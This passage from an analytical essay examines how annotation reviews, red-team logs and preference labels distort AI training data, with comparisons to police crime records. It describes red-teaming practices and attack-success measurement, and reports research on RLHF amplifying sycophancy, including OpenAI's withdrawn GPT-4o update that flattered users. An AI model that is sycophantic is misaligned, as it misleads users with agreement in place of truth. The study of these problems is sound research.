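Rejections can limit a worker's access to other jobs. On Mechanical Turk, requesters can set a minimum approval rating, and those in the study used cutoffs of 95, 98 or 99 percent. A worker with 25 rejections in 1,000 tasks has a rating of 97.5 percent and would miss the two higher cutoffs. If those rejections were for honest but unusual answers, later projects with those cutoffs would lose that person's opinions too, even if their requesters wanted a wide range of views. One requester who hoped to reach the general public accepted only workers with ratings of at least 99 percent.

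Rothschild and colleagues cite earlier work by Kapania, Taylor and Wang on how the search for consensus can silence or even penalise workers with minority opinions. They also argue, citing studies by Miceli and colleagues, that the industry more often treats data workers as possible sources of bias than as experts on the data.

The requesters had practical reasons for checking, since some had seen workers choose the same option every time or finish implausibly fast. But speed is an ambiguous sign, because someone who does a task all day will probably be faster than the requester who designed it. The interviews relied on requesters' own accounts, mostly of projects that did not involve preference labels. They show how disagreement can be recorded as an error, but not how often this happens at AI developers.

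### How cancelling a crime compares

Police can also cancel a crime after recording it. In England and Wales, a force may do this if additional verifiable information shows that no crime took place, or for a few other reasons, such as a duplicate entry. Inspectors have found that officers sometimes cancel crimes wrongly.

The police rule is stricter than the review practices that Rothschild and colleagues describe. An officer is supposed to have new information before cancelling a crime, but a requester could reject an answer just because most other workers disagreed with it. A cancelled crime also normally stays on file with a reason, so an inspector can reconsider the decision, whereas a rejected label may leave no trace in the dataset.

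Police forces and annotation vendors have similar incentives. A police force can make its own figures look better by cancelling crime records, and a vendor can make its own agreement rate look better by removing labels that disagree with the majority.

Developers can also control disagreement by choosing their annotators. OpenAI selected InstructGPT's annotators partly for their agreement with its researchers, while Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement. OpenAI's policy takes effect before there are any records to cancel, so an auditor could find no rejected labels because the people who might have disagreed never joined the project. Anthropic's policy is closer to a police force accepting every report and cancelling none. It keeps unusual opinions along with misreadings and random clicks.

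Neither company tested which policy produces a better model. Screening also doesn't seem to have made OpenAI's annotators more uniform, since its unscreened second group agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened group did.

Clearer instructions and easier pairs can raise agreement between annotators without excluding anyone. This counts against a claim in *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a critical review of annotation practices, that high agreement scores require removing divergent annotators or labels. But an outsider who sees only a high score can't tell whether the developer improved the guideline or removed the people who disagreed.

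### Is disagreement worth keeping?

Many researchers now argue that developers should treat disagreement among annotators as information. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) distinguishes three sources: problems with the task or the quality of the work, ambiguity in the text, and differences in annotators' perspectives. Only the first is clearly a defect. If a joke is ambiguous, a 60–40 split over whether it is offensive describes the joke better than a unanimous label would.

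*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on people's judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain it. For a choice between two replies, though, a persistent split would not rule out chance, because annotators choosing at random with fixed odds would produce the same split. Asking the same people again would help distinguish real disagreement from chance, because those with settled opinions would mostly repeat their answers.

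Opinion is hard to separate from noise in the PluriHarms ratings. Li and colleagues told annotators to use their own values and treated disagreement as a signal, while Ghafouri and colleagues found evidence of instability in the same 15,000 ratings. Annotators' traits explained about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent when the analysis included combinations of traits, while characteristics of the prompts explained 27 percent. Li and colleagues point out that their design limited how much traits could explain, because most of the variation was between prompts. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from lasting differences between people, and some from unstable answers.

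*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that keeping annotators' disagreements in the data can help. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender, then trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings: all of them, the majority rating, only ratings with full agreement, the first person's rating, and the average. Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by about 53 percent more than using the majority rating did.

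Unless the training sets were the same size, some of this benefit may have come from having more data rather than from preserving disagreement. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 replies, so a majority vote leaves at most a third as many training examples. A less toxic model also doesn't necessarily represent minority opinions better.

Keeping all disagreement has practical drawbacks. With a budget for 9,000 labels, a developer can have 9,000 pairs judged once or 3,000 pairs judged three times. The second option reveals disagreement but covers fewer situations. Random clicks also stay in the data along with sincere minority views. And because a chatbot has to give one reply at a time, someone has to decide how much weight each view gets, even if the dataset preserves all of them.

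Models that predict each annotator's answers separately seem to work worst for the people they are meant to help, those who often disagree with other annotators. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that such models were more accurate for annotators who tended to agree with others, and that having more labels from an annotator did not significantly improve the predictions for that person. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts, found that modelling annotators individually widened the agreement gap on borderline cases.

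None of these methods can recover what the form left out. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that a choice between two replies hides differences of opinion even if the dataset keeps every annotator's answer.

Developers can keep annotators' disagreements on record without training on all of them. They can store each original label with any change a reviewer made and the reason for it, then decide separately which labels to use. Storage costs far less than paying people to read the replies. If developers later find that a filter removed sincere opinions, they can restore them without hiring anyone again.

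## Why red-team logs show where people looked

Red-teamers choose much of what they try, whereas annotators who compare replies judge whatever the developer shows them. A red-team log therefore depends on where people searched as well as on where the model fails. If the log has no failures on a topic, the model may be safe there, or nobody may have tested it. Arrest records for drug dealing are ambiguous in the same way, because officers can only record the dealing they come across.

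### When records direct the patrols

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied what happens when police use their own records to decide where to patrol. They tested an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software. It forecasts the next day's crime in each part of a city from the type, place and time of past recorded crimes. Using it can create a loop:

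1. Police record more crimes in the places they patrol most.
2. The algorithm learns from these records and forecasts more crime there.
3. The department sends extra officers to the places with the highest forecasts.
4. Those officers see and record crimes that they would have missed elsewhere.
5. The new records feed into the next forecast.

To check the police records, Lum and Isaac estimated drug crime without police data, by combining a national health survey with a simulated population matched to the residents of Oakland, California. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as other areas. They then ran the algorithm on Oakland's records for each day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although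 estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

They then simulated the rest of the loop by adding 20 percent to the crimes observed in each place the algorithm targeted and feeding the extra crimes into later forecasts. The forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the targeted places, although the simulation had not changed how much crime there was. The 20 percent was an assumption, so the result shows that the loop can happen but not how strong it is in a real city. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues later used a mathematical model to prove why police can keep returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

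Some readers objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data were a version of the department's crime reports, and that the article had simplified the description. Still, the loop is probably weaker for burglary than for drug crime, because burglary victims call the police regardless of where officers patrol.

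### The matching loop in red teaming

Suppose a model fails in 10 percent of attempts on each of two topics, A and B, and an early log contains 60 failures on A and 40 on B. If the developer divides the next 1,000 attempts in the same proportion, attackers will find about 60 more failures on A and 40 more on B, so A will still look like the bigger problem. If the developer instead gives A 800 of the attempts, attackers will find about 80 more failures on A and 20 more on B, and A's share of the log will rise from 60 to about 70 percent.

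Dividing failures by attempts solves this problem, since 80 out of 800 and 20 out of 200 are both 10 percent. But the developer can only do this if it also keeps the attempts that didn't produce a failure, and it can't calculate a rate for a topic that nobody tried.

Researchers have so far documented parts of this loop more clearly than the whole. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system that starts from a curated set of prompts and searches for new failures. The paper reports that the system needed an explicit diversity requirement to stop it from producing variants of the same attack, and a coverage requirement to stop it from missing whole categories.

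Human teams can also search narrowly. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of 17 people involved in red teaming in China, quotes a worker at a social media company whose four-person team divides up a list of keywords. The team discusses only the assigned keywords. If earlier failures determine which keywords go on such a list, the team will keep searching in areas where failures have already been found.

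Repairing failures can break the loop. A developer that fixes the failures on topic A should find fewer of them next time, which gives it a reason to send attackers to other topics.

### Who made the 38,961 attacks

The dataset that Ganguli and colleagues released in 2022 is now mainly of historical interest as a test of models, but it is still useful for studying how attackers search. Of the 324 attackers, 307 came from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. They received a short list of example topics but could choose their own. Their instructions were to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep each attack to one subject.

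About 50 people made roughly 80 percent of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. The dataset therefore reflects the interests and habits of a small group. About two-thirds of the 115 attackers who answered a demographic survey had a college degree.

Pay probably also affected where people looked. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they could earn more per hour by working faster. Some reused one request many times, changing a few words. Ganguli and colleagues considered these attacks low-quality and blamed the incentive.

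Concern for the workers also influenced which topics they tried. Anthropic encouraged them to choose only topics they could tolerate, and when reviewers later labelled a sample by topic, child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common labels. Workers may have avoided these subjects, or few people may have thought of them, or both, so the low counts are weak evidence of how well the models handled them.

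The log also had gaps that Anthropic knew about. The models' training data included computer code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that involved writing code. Anthropic staff had informally found kinds of successful attack that do not appear in the release.

The number of attacks on each model reflects what Anthropic needed. One of the twelve models received 17,739 attacks, almost half the total, because Anthropic was using those conversations to train its preference model. The other eleven received between 1,151 and 3,081 each. Someone who only counted failures would probably conclude that the most attacked model was by far the worst.

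The dataset is better evidence of which model resisted these attackers than of all the ways the models could fail. Anthropic assigned attackers to models at random without telling them which model they had, and the main results held after Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for differences in the attackers' ability.

### How instructions change the topics

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to control where attackers looked. The team included Lum and Isaac, and most of its members worked at Google DeepMind. A program wrote each attacker's instructions by filling in a template with randomly chosen values, such as the safety rule to target, the kind of use to imitate and, for some rules, the demographic group to target. Attackers still chose the specific topic. The 225 attackers produced 8,360 conversations in January 2024. Their pay depended on the time they spent, so they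 had no financial reason to rush.

Weidinger and colleagues then compared samples from four sources: STAR, Anthropic's dataset, a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker convention, and real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They grouped the conversations by similarity into 20 clusters and named each cluster's topic by hand. The table shows the share of each sample that fell into each of seven clusters, calculated from their counts.

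| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Racism | 2.0% | 2.1% | 16.2% | 1.7% |
| Medicine and wellness | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% | 3.9% |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
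| Image analysis and software | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 13.5% |

STAR's attackers mostly targeted the topics their instructions specified. The other two projects gave more open instructions, but their conversations also clustered, around different topics. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open instructions do not produce broader coverage than specific ones. This is reasonable, but the projects also used different models and recruited different people, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

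The last column stands out because advice and software account for about 44 percent of the conversations that users flagged but no more than 1.3 percent of any red-team sample. Where red-teamers chose to look doesn't explain the whole gap. STAR's attackers couldn't upload files, for example, and a user may flag an answer because it is useless rather than dangerous. User flags are also biased, because they miss failures that users don't notice or don't mind. But they can reveal failures in areas that red-teamers didn't test.

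### One log, several success rates

Developers and researchers often summarise red teaming with an attack success rate, the share of attacks that someone judged successful. This rate depends heavily on what counts as an attack and as a success.

Suppose attackers try each of 100 forbidden requests ten times, making 1,000 conversations. They rate success from 0 to 4. They give 60 conversations a 3 or 4, and these cover 30 of the requests. They give another 90 conversations a 1 or 2. Together, the 150 conversations with ratings above zero cover 55 requests. The same log then gives four different rates:

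| Rating needed for success | Share of conversations | Share of requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 6% | 30% |
| 1 or higher | 15% | 55% |

All four are correct, but comparing one model's 6 percent with another's 55 percent would be meaningless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together make a comparison sound. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities the two rates estimate must be meaningful to compare. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately measure its own quantity.

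They found that a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat failed the first condition. The reported success rates were 89 percent for the study's own method and 31 percent for a rival. For its own method, the study generated 392 replies to each request and judged the one that a scoring model rated most likely to count as a success. For the rival, it judged a single reply.

The number of tries can make an enormous difference. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K tries is:

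1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has a 1 percent chance of success, 392 tries will produce at least one success 98 percent of the time. The study's method may still have been better than the one it was compared with, but the two rates aren't enough to establish that.

A measurement of a model's safety can be invalid because of the requests used. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that some were harmless, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. They thought that answering only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, so a model that sensibly answers the others can look unsafe.

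The judge can also make a given type of error more often on one model than another. In their example, models A and B both actually fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80 percent of each model's replies. Suppose it catches 76 percent of A's failures and wrongly flags 16 percent of A's safe replies, while for B the figures are 90 and 30 percent. A's measured failure rate is then 46 percent (0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16) and B's is 60 percent, so B looks worse even though the two models are equally safe.

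Changing the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite tests in which an attack's success rate, measured with a judge that followed fixed rules, was 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 percent on Haiku and 36 percent on Sonnet.

Human judges disagree too. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks again. The attacker and reviewers had low agreement on the five-point scale, with a kappa of 0.32. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised kappa to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's rating raised it to 0.55. In STAR, annotators from the targeted group said the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50 percent of cases, while other annotators said so in 41 percent.

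The choice of measure also affected one of Anthropic's main findings. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew larger according to the preference model's scores, but the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The preference model's scores were not an independent measure, because Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to get high scores from that model.

### Failures that never reach the log

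Someone decides what a red-team attack should cover before it begins. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had built red-team datasets from scratch or adapted existing ones. Adapting a dataset can carry an earlier team's choices into a new project. The researchers conclude that the way these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook who is using a model, the context and the type of interaction.

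Public events have a similar limit. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) is based on 26 interviews and the observation of three such events. Participants could test only systems that developers had already built, so they had no direct say in what to build or whether to build it. Singh and colleagues also stress that deciding what counts as a failure requires a value judgement. A behaviour that the developer considers acceptable may never enter the log, even if an attacker sees it.

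Managers can stop a search when they dislike the results. A worker at an outsourced red-teaming firm, interviewed for *Organization Matters*, said furious leaders had ordered the team to halt its attacks. "They want the blue team to win," the worker said, meaning the defenders. This is one person's account, but it shows how a log can stop growing even though the model still fails.

The same study found that some organisations have the same people do both the attacking and the defending. This can speed up repairs, but it also makes it easier to fix a problem without writing it down, so that outsiders see neither the failure nor the repair. Nobody knows how often this happens, because it leaves no record.

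Other findings are written up in reports that are never published. In October 2024, around 40 researchers spent two days testing AI systems in an exercise under a programme run by NIST, the US standards agency. They found 139 new ways to make the systems fail, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. One participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the team's report never came out. The participant hints at a political reason by pointing to the date, January 2025, when a new US administration took office, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

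Ganguli and colleagues wrote that most organisations have strong incentives not to share red-team findings, because the findings can be embarrassing or reveal weaknesses that others could exploit. Before releasing their own data, they listed bad publicity as one disadvantage of doing so. Legal liability is another plausible reason not to share, since a log could show that a company knew about a failure before somebody got hurt.

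Outside evaluators often work under confidentiality agreements. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, disclosed that it had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under such an agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its public report. After a similar review of METR's GPT-5 report, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the group had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said the cuts had not affected its conclusions or tone. Sato considered the review reasonable for a public report not meant as formal oversight. Readers know about the cuts but have to trust METR's account of their effect.

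### Does a log for repair need to be representative?

A developer can reasonably reply that red teaming is supposed to find faults, and that one dangerous answer is worth fixing however unusual the attack was. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", showing that a failure is possible without trying to measure how common it is. For this purpose, it makes sense for attackers to look where they expect trouble.

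The reply is weaker when the developer uses the log to set priorities or reassure others. A developer who sees ten failures on one topic and two on another can't tell which needs more work without knowing how many attempts each received. In practice, people easily mix the two purposes. An industry safety specialist told Singh and colleagues that red teaming makes up for the lack of good evaluations and "is our evaluation to some extent".

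Some developers now estimate ordinary failure rates separately. OpenAI's 2026 safety report *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes a pilot test based on anonymised conversations that were broadly representative of how people had used an earlier model. This is a much better way to estimate what typical users will encounter, but a poor way to find rare failures. If a dangerous reply occurs once in a million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 1 percent chance of including one, whereas a skilled attacker might find one in an afternoon.

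## How distorted records change the trained model

A reward model can still work well with thousands of unrelated errors in its preference labels, but a few hundred errors in the same direction can change its behaviour.

### Random mistakes and shared habits

Suppose two replies are equally good, but one is longer. If annotators only make random mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, each reply should win about half the time. The longer reply could easily win 45 or 55 of 100 labels by luck, but its share of 10,000 labels would almost certainly be between 48 and 52 percent.

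If annotators share a habit of choosing the longer reply 60 percent of the time, perhaps because their reviewer likes detail, the longer reply will win about 60 of 100 labels and about 6,000 of 10,000. Collecting more labels will make the wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

Developers rarely collect thousands of labels for one pair of replies, so training averages over labels from many different pairs. If longer replies win more often than their quality justifies, the reward model learns to give higher scores for length. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) calls features like length and an agreeable tone "shortcuts", because a reward model can use them to predict labels without assessing what the annotators were supposed to assess.

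Random mistakes also shrink the gap between the scores of better and worse replies. Suppose careful annotators would choose reply A over reply B 80 percent of the time, but mistakes reverse a random fifth of the labels. A is then chosen 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. More labels won't restore the gap, but A still scores higher as long as mistakes reverse fewer than half of the labels.

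### How a 60–40 habit can become 58 to 1

Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap between two scores gives:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If annotators choose the longer of two equally good replies 60 percent of the time, the reward model should score the longer reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The developer then trains the language model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty:

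average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the model's probabilities for different replies move away from those of the starting model. The number β (beta) sets the price of moving away. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small one lets it chase the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard solution:

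new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. If the starting model was equally likely to give either reply, the new odds in favour of the longer one are exp(0.405/β), which is 1.5 to the power 1/β. With a β of 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, the same as the annotators' split. With a β of 0.1, they are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model would give the longer reply about 98 percent of the time when choosing between the two.

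Training amplifies smaller habits in the same way. With a β of 0.1, the shift from 50 to 53 percent in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothetical strain example would produce odds of about 3.3 to 1.

Training also magnifies real differences in quality, which is why developers do it. But a habit that annotators share can offset those differences. Suppose annotators would prefer a short, correct reply to a long, wrong one 60–40 on correctness alone, but their habit of favouring longer replies gives the wrong one an equal advantage. The two effects cancel out, so training favours neither reply. If the habit were slightly stronger, training would favour the wrong one. A shared habit is therefore most harmful when the real difference in quality is small or hard for annotators to see.

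The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. In one experiment they used a β of 0.02, at which a reward gap of 0.405 would in theory produce odds of more than 600 million to 1.

Real training stops far short of the perfect end point the formula describes, because developers train for a limited number of steps. The language model also can't set the odds for each pair of replies separately, because it uses the same internal numbers to answer every prompt. The reward model has a similar limitation and may not reproduce the 0.405 gap exactly. The figure of 58 to 1 shows which way training pushes and how hard it could push, but it doesn't predict how often a finished chatbot will give long replies.

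### How few slanted labels it takes

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (*From Lists to Emojis*, 2024) tested how many consistently slanted labels it takes to change a reward model. They removed all examples containing lists from a preference dataset, then added pairs in which the preferred reply contained a list and the rejected one was otherwise the same. The added pairs made up 0.7 percent of the dataset, no more than about 500. On test pairs that differed only in whether they had a list, the reward model's preference for the list rose from 51 to 77.5 percent. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised its preference for bold text from 57.5 to 88 percent.

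A version of Llama 3 that already used plenty of lists and bold text used even more after being trained with such reward models. This also happened with the reward model that had seen no slanted pairs, so those pairs can't explain the whole increase.

The experiment made the slant unusually easy to learn. Every added label favoured the same format, the two replies differed only in format, and the researchers had removed the examples that might have taught the model otherwise. Real annotators' habits are less consistent, and long replies are often better. Still, reward models already in use show similar leanings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models and AI judges favoured verbose replies 60.1 percent of the time and more visibly structured ones 89.5 percent of the time.

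Subtracting points for length, an obvious remedy, can create a new problem. When Lamparth and colleagues did this while training a small Llama model, its replies became shorter, but it also sounded more confident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, which did not happen without the penalty. They also examined 30 published works on removing biases of this kind and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had gone away rather than moved to another feature.

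### Do annotators reward agreement?

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or good judgement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an influential early study, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in preference labels. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They measured how well each feature predicted the workers' choices, holding the others constant.

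Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply won, though not always the best. The workers also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but training with a β of 0.1 would in theory amplify an increase from 50 to 56 percent into odds of about 11 to 1.

The effect of optimising for the reward model of Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, depended on the method. Sampling several replies and keeping the one with the highest score made a model less likely to repeat users' mistakes, but reinforcement learning made it more likely to do so. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference labels were probably not the only cause.

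Newer evidence narrows the finding further. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They used an AI grader to assess whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred reply agreed more or less strongly than the other.

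| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because of who gave the feedback, what examples they saw and what they had to judge. They also warn that a reward model could learn to reward agreement from many examples where users are right, and then also reward it when users are wrong.

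This suggests that some ways of collecting feedback reward unwarranted agreement on some subjects. It counts against the idea that people generally want flattery and pass that preference on to models.

### When training makes a model more sycophantic

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training will amplify a preference for agreement. They considered a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divided the starting model's possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the user. Training increases agreement if exp(reward/β) is higher on average for the agreeing replies. When β is large, training is gentle and this amounts to comparing the two groups' average rewards.

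With a small β, a few very high scores can decide the result. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time. Every correction scores 1, while 90 percent of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 10 percent score 2. Corrections average 1 and agreeing replies average 0.2, so a developer who checked only the averages would expect training to reduce agreement. With a β of 1, agreement does fall, from 50 to about 38 percent. With a β of 0.1, the trained model almost always gives the kind of agreeing reply that scores 2, and its agreement rises above 99 percent.

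The starting model matters too. If it almost never agrees with a particular false belief, training has little to amplify.

To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added wrong suggestions from the user to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. When the researchers sampled more replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the prompts where corrections scored higher. They didn't trace the scores back to particular human labels.

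Shapira and colleagues also suspect that sycophancy gets worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies, because someone with a misconception may prefer a reply that repeats it. Bai and colleagues' workers did both jobs, while OpenAI's annotators mostly judged replies to customers' prompts. Nobody has yet compared the two arrangements directly.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

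In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

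The checks before release had mostly looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the company had added to training. If users tend to reward flattery, these ratings will favour a flattering model in both training and the trial.

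This is the clearest public case of a feedback signal apparently shifting a widely used chatbot in an unwanted direction. But the ratings came from ordinary users rather than paid annotators, and OpenAI changed several things at once. It called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the new signal. The case is therefore better evidence that a feedback signal can shift a chatbot's behaviour than of how much this one contributed.

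### Why reward models tolerate so many wrong labels

Other experiments suggest that reward models can still perform well when many labels are wrong. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed randomly chosen labels in four preference datasets, including Helpful and Harmless, and concluded that performance held up until 30 to 40 percent were wrong. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a quarter of labels with random ones, and accuracy on a standard benchmark fell only from 84.3 to 80.4 percent. With half of the labels random, accuracy was still 75.7 percent, partly because a random label is right about half the time.

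When Shen and colleagues reversed 30 percent of the labels, most of their reward models kept more than 90 percent of their best accuracy, but one kept only 79 percent. With the same proportional loss, a model that had been right 70 percent of the time would be right 55 percent of the time, not much better than a coin toss.

Accuracy also doesn't capture some of the damage, because it measures which reply scored higher but not by how much. Shen and colleagues found that randomly reversing labels pushed the predicted probabilities towards 50 percent, as random mistakes would be expected to. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed labels in the Helpful and Harmless data and found that the average score gap between preferred and rejected replies halved once about 16 percent of labels were wrong with a small reward model, and about 33 percent with a larger one. Reversing 10 percent lowered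 accuracy by less than one point.

Wu also found that noisier labels made the scores depend more on length. Even when the labels contained nothing useful to learn, the reward model's scores tended to follow the length of the replies. Random labelling mistakes can therefore make a reward model rely more on length as a shortcut, even if the annotators have no preference for long replies.

Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. The harm to the reward model depends on which pairs are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward models learned almost nothing useful, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps did much less harm.

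More data can partly make up for random errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that performance still followed the same overall trend when 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels were wrong, and suggested that training needs more comparisons for the noise to average out.

These experiments are compatible with the list experiment because Zhang and colleagues' labels consistently favoured one feature, while randomly reversed labels err in both directions. A developer who knows only that 10 percent of labels are wrong therefore can't tell how much damage to expect.

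### What happened when researchers repaired the labels

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for faulty labels that were already in the Helpful and Harmless data. Their method builds on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory that credits each member of a team with their average contribution across all possible teams. Applied directly to training data, it would require retraining a model on an enormous number of different subsets. Song and colleagues used a cheaper approximation:

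1. For each record, find the 15 records with the most similar prompts.
2. Ask a language model how likely it thinks the recorded choice is.
3. Show it one of the similar records as an example and ask again, repeating this for all 15.
4. Flag the record if the examples make the recorded choice unusually less likely, or unusually more likely. In the second case, the model typically found the choice very implausible to begin with.
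5. Have an AI judge compare each flagged record with the similar record that contradicts it most.

The method flagged 8,500 of the 160,800 training records, and the judge marked 3,873 of these and their neighbours as faulty. The judge marked the labels as wrong in 32.4 percent of the flagged records, more than twice the 14.9 percent for records chosen at random.

Song and colleagues then trained a model separately on the original data and on a repaired version, in which they reversed labels the judge had marked as wrong and removed pairs where it had marked both records as faulty. On the full test set, repair raised the model's accuracy in picking the preferred reply from 68.45 to 68.96 percent, or about 44 more correct answers out of 8,535. Deleting almost all the flagged records without consulting the judge worked nearly as well, at 68.79 percent. Each figure comes from a single training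 run. On 142 test pairs whose labels the judge had reversed, repair raised accuracy from 69.0 to 70.4 percent, and deletion raised it to 72.5 percent.

The small overall gain fits the evidence that reward models tolerate scattered mistakes. When Song and colleagues trained a model on the unrepaired data, it picked the recorded choice in only 41 percent of the faulty records, compared with 71 percent of the clean ones, because the rest of the data had already largely outweighed the bad labels.

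The repair also left many suspect labels in place, so the half-point gain can't be treated as the full effect of bad labels. If the judge's 14.9 percent fault rate for random records held throughout the dataset, about 24,000 records would be faulty, roughly six times as many as it confirmed. The judge may have been too strict, and three AI judges who checked the test set agreed on only 48 percent of pairs.

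It provides even less evidence about shared distortions, because the method looks for records that conflict with similar records or with the language model's predictions. If most workers favoured long replies, labels reflecting that preference would match similar records, and a worker's choice of a better, shorter reply would stand out. An AI judge with the same bias might then wrongly change that worker's label.

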